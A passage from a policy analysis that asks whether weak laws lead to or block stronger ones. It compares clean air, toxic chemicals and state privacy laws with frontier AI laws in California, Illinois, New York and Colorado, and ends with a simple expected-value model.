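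Congress then passed a much stricter law in 1970. It required national air quality standards, ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about six years, and let citizens sue polluters.

The weak laws clearly helped in at least one way. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first national standards in April 1971, four months after President Nixon signed the act. It could work this fast largely because federal scientists had already reviewed the evidence on most of the pollutants covered by the standards under the 1967 law.

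It is less clear that the weak laws persuaded Congress to act. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Nixon was competing with Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely presidential rival, to look tough on pollution. Charles Jones argued in *Clean Air* (1975) that public pressure led Congress to require far more than anyone then knew how to achieve. The Supreme Court later noted, in *Train v. NRDC* (1975), that the states had made little progress under the 1967 act. So the early laws failed to achieve their own aims, and that failure became an argument for replacing them.

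### Toxic chemicals, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without a safety review. The EPA could order a company to test one of them only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was substantial. Without test data, the agency often couldn't show either.

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989 under section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it was the "least burdensome" way to reduce the risk. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that section before Congress overhauled the act in June 2016.

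This case fits the blocking hypothesis in one important respect, because the act made it hard to gather the evidence that would have justified a stronger law. But it doesn't prove that Congress would have passed a stronger law without the act. Such a law would have been unlikely to pass in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was trying to reduce regulation.

Pressure from other governments helped end the delay. The EU adopted much stricter chemical rules in 2006, and American states began to restrict individual substances. The chemical industry's main trade group called for a modernized federal law in 2009, partly because its members wanted one set of rules. The 2016 act gave the EPA more power and companies more protection from state rules.

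The comparison with SB 53 is uncomfortable, because its narrow reporting definition may also keep the state from gathering the evidence for stronger rules.

### The spread of a weak privacy law

State privacy laws show how quickly legislators can copy a weak text. California passed the first comprehensive one in 2018, after campaigners proposed a ballot measure. Virginia followed in 2021 with a law that industry preferred. An Amazon lobbyist had given the sponsor the text, according to *The State of Privacy*, a 2024 report by Fitzgerald, Williams and Cross that Legal Dive summarizes. The text was based on a Washington state bill that companies including Amazon and Comcast had already influenced. By early 2024, The Record reports, every state with a comprehensive privacy law except California closely followed Virginia's model.

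The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, grades state privacy laws with the consumer group U.S. PIRG. EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025) reports eight Fs and no As among 19 laws. The state-by-state list in LexisNexis (2025) has nine Fs, which is the number needed for the grades to add up to 19.

| Grade in 2025 | States |
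|---|---|
| B+ | California |
| B− | Maryland |
| C+ | Colorado |
| C | New Jersey |
| C− | Delaware, Minnesota, Oregon |
| D | Connecticut, Montana, New Hampshire |
| F | Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia |

On the usual four-point scale, the average is just under a D. The grades reflect the priorities of groups that want strict limits on data collection, and a business group would surely grade differently. They also measure how strong each law is but not the effect of Virginia's model, without which some of the nine failing states might have passed no law at all.

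Some states improved their laws despite the model. Maryland passed the second-strongest law in the country in 2024, with limits on the data that companies may collect and a ban on selling sensitive data. Connecticut added protections for health data and minors in 2023, although it still got a D. California voters strengthened their state's law in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it. California had started with the strongest text, which suggests that a strong first law may be a better basis for later improvements than a weak one.

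### Illinois brings back the audits

California legislators cut an audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and Illinois adopted one within a year. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first of the three to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required.

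According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a senator filed the bill in January 2025, but it was a placeholder until May 2026. The first real text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed on 11 May. The Senate passed a revised version 52–5 on 21 May, and the House approved it 110–0 on 27 May. The table compares the first text with the version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

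| Subject | 11 May | 21 May | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 | Weakened |
| Who may audit | No stated qualifications | Must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company | Strengthened |
| Failures in the audit report | Every instance the auditor finds | "Material deviations", with reasons | Weakened |
| Other contents of the report | Internal controls | Also methods, staff and conflicts of interest | Strengthened |
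| What the state can see | The full report, unless federal law requires redactions | A report without trade secrets and other sensitive information | Weakened |
| Following federal rules instead | Possible for incident reports | Possible for the whole act, but only if the federal rules require similar audits | Mixed |
| Registration and fees | None | From 2027 | Added |
| Local rules on frontier models | Not mentioned | Blocked | Weakened |

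There are four losses, three gains and one mixed change. The loss of access is probably the most serious, because a company can now hide some of its own auditor's findings from the regulator. The new rules for auditors are a real gain, since they also forbid a company to make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Postponing the audits by a year matters less, although the same change delayed the duty to publish a safety framework until 2028.

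The Daily Herald reports that the later amendments answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a group that had also sponsored SB 53. The second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, contained two concessions that were gone two days later. It stated that a developer was not responsible as the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified, and it barred local governments from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial messages.

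Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as a move from transparency to verification. This is fair, but an auditor mainly checks whether a company has published what it must and followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily.

Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. Legislators passed the bill in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face showed how much this definition leaves out. The Illinois act thus built stricter audit requirements on SB 53 but kept its limits on incident reporting.

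SB 53 probably helped the Illinois bill pass. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that legislators modelled the bill on the California and New York laws. Large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so an auditor would have something to check and companies would face little extra paperwork. But SB 1047, New York's first draft and the July version of SB 53 had all included audits, so the idea didn't come from the enacted SB 53. In Pahle and colleagues' terms, SB 53 lowered the cost barrier, while the political barrier was lower in Illinois for reasons that may have had little to do with California's law.

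### A registry before the audits

California's AB 1405 takes a different approach to strengthening the law, by preparing for an audit duty before one exists. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) examined in July 2025 would have the Government Operations Agency run a public registry of AI auditors from 2027. Auditors would have to enroll before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires. They could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and the public could report misconduct.

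The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the bill because it considered AI auditing immature, saying the field lacked standards for audits, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 would supply the rules on conduct but help less with standards, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices" that hardly exist yet.

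Oakland Privacy, a supporter, expected a market for auditors to develop anyway and thought the state should help it along. A registry makes auditors easier to find but doesn't bring them paying clients. Illinois's law does so from 2028, so it may do more to create the profession. The objection that nobody can do the work would then be weaker against a later California bill.

### New York and Colorado go the other way

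New York's experience supports the blocking hypothesis. Without SB 53, Governor Hochul would have had no enacted text to offer in place of the stricter RAISE Act, though she might still have demanded cuts.

Colorado passed a strong law first and then scaled it back. Its 2024 act on AI discrimination was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later moved the date to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that attempts to amend the act in 2025 had failed. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged the act in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (date from Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

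Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system is involved in a major decision about them, and give more information on request if the decision goes against them. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect.

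Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, in testimony quoted by Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). He also said that the new bill reflected the Trump administration's different approach to AI. A task force that Polis had convened on the advice of the state's Chamber of Commerce wrote most of the new bill, and some of its meetings were closed to the public.

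The delay probably mattered as much as the lobbying. Two years after Polis signed the act, no company had complied with it and nobody had used it to challenge a decision. Opponents could describe expected costs, but supporters had no results to point to. Illinois could have the same problem, because companies have until 2028 to argue against audits that nobody has yet tried.

Rodriguez did improve one part of the task force's draft. The draft gave companies up to 90 days to correct an alleged violation. The final bill allows 60 days, and the correction period expires in 2030 unless legislators renew it. The industry will therefore have to win another vote to keep the law from becoming stricter.

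### What separates the two outcomes

Four features of a law or its circumstances seem to matter most.

| Law | Does something force a review? | Can officials tighten the rules? | Can other governments be stricter? | Was there a shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality Act, 1967 | Yes, funding for three years | Partly | Mostly, but only California for new cars | Public alarm around 1970 |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Weakly, since funding authority expired in 1983 but money continued | On paper | Mostly | No single event |
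| Virginia's privacy law, 2021 | Only once, by a work group that had to report in 2021 | No | Yes, other states | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Weakly, through yearly advice to legislators | Very little | Other states, but not Californian cities | Hugging Face, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as replaced in 2026 | No fixed date | Yes, on reporting | Other states | Hugging Face, 2026 |

Review clauses help most when ignoring them has consequences. From 2029, the Illinois agency must report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the act, but legislators can ignore the report. A duty or exemption that expires is harder to ignore. But an expiry date can also help opponents if it applies to a protection.

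Rulemaking power lets officials respond without a new vote, so New York's office could widen its reporting rules after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But the EPA had rulemaking power over chemicals for 40 years and could rarely use it because the burden of proof was too high.

A ban on stricter local rules does little damage to frontier AI law if it binds only cities and counties, because states are more likely to pass strong rules. A federal ban on state laws would do much more damage. Illinois could not have added audits under such a ban, and no state could test whether audits work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national compliance standard in practice. That makes compliance easier for companies, but it also reduces the kind of conflict between state rules that pushed the chemical industry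 to accept a stronger federal law.

A shock can lead legislators to reopen a subject, but they still have to work out what to write. Congress could act quickly in 1970 because staff, evidence and drafts already existed. AI legislators can now return to the provisions on audits and incident reports that they deleted from earlier drafts, which is one lasting benefit of having written them.

These cases can't show how often weak laws lead to stronger ones. The air pollution and toxic chemicals cases are famous because their outcomes were striking. A fair estimate would require following every weak technology law passed in a fixed period.

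### Putting later laws into the estimate

An estimate of a law's value should compare what may follow if the weak bill passes with what may follow if legislators refuse it. Suppose that a strong law would be worth *S* points of protection a year and the weak bill *F* points. Legislators will reconsider the subject after *t* years, and the estimate covers *T* years in all. If the weak bill passes now, its expected value is:

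tF + (T − t) × [sS + (1 − s)F]

Here *s* is the chance that the strong law then replaces it. If legislators refuse the bill, they get nothing for *t* years. They then have a chance *u* of passing the strong law and a chance *w* of passing the weak one, so the value of refusing is:

(T − t) × (uS + wF)

In this invented example, the strong law is worth 100 points a year, legislators return to the subject after three years, and the estimate covers ten years.

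| Assumption | *F* | *s* | *u* | *w* | Pass it now | Refuse it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stone | 40 | 40% | 25% | 35% | 568 | 273 | +295 |
| Blocking | 40 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 421 | 406 | +15 |
| Blocking by a mostly symbolic law | 20 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 228 | 378 | −150 |

For the first row, passing the bill gives 3 × 40 = 120 points in the first three years and 7 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40) = 448 in the next seven.

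In the second row, passing the weak bill cuts the chance of a strong law from 50% to 5% but is still slightly better than refusing, because the early protection and the certainty of having some law make up for the loss. Refusing is better only if it would give the strong law more than a 52% chance. The result is very different in the third row because the weak law gives the public little protection while it waits for a stronger one. Lowering the chance of a strong law is therefore most dangerous when the weak law does almost nothing.

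The comparison depends on the gap between *s* and *u*, so a high *s* alone doesn't show that the weak law helped. For example, Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If his successor signs a bill with audits, the change of governor may explain it better than SB 53 does.

The estimate also needs to include the chance that legislators later retreat from the law, as they did in Colorado. If there is a 20% chance that they cut the weak law from 40 points a year to 10, its expected value falls by 7 × 0.2 × 30 = 42 points. That turns the small gain in the second row into a loss, unless a law passed later would face the same risk.

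The example counts every year equally, but someone who expects the most dangerous AI models within three years should give those years most of the weight. That favors passing the weak bill now, if its duties start soon enough to matter. A law whose audits begin in 2028 loses part of that advantage.
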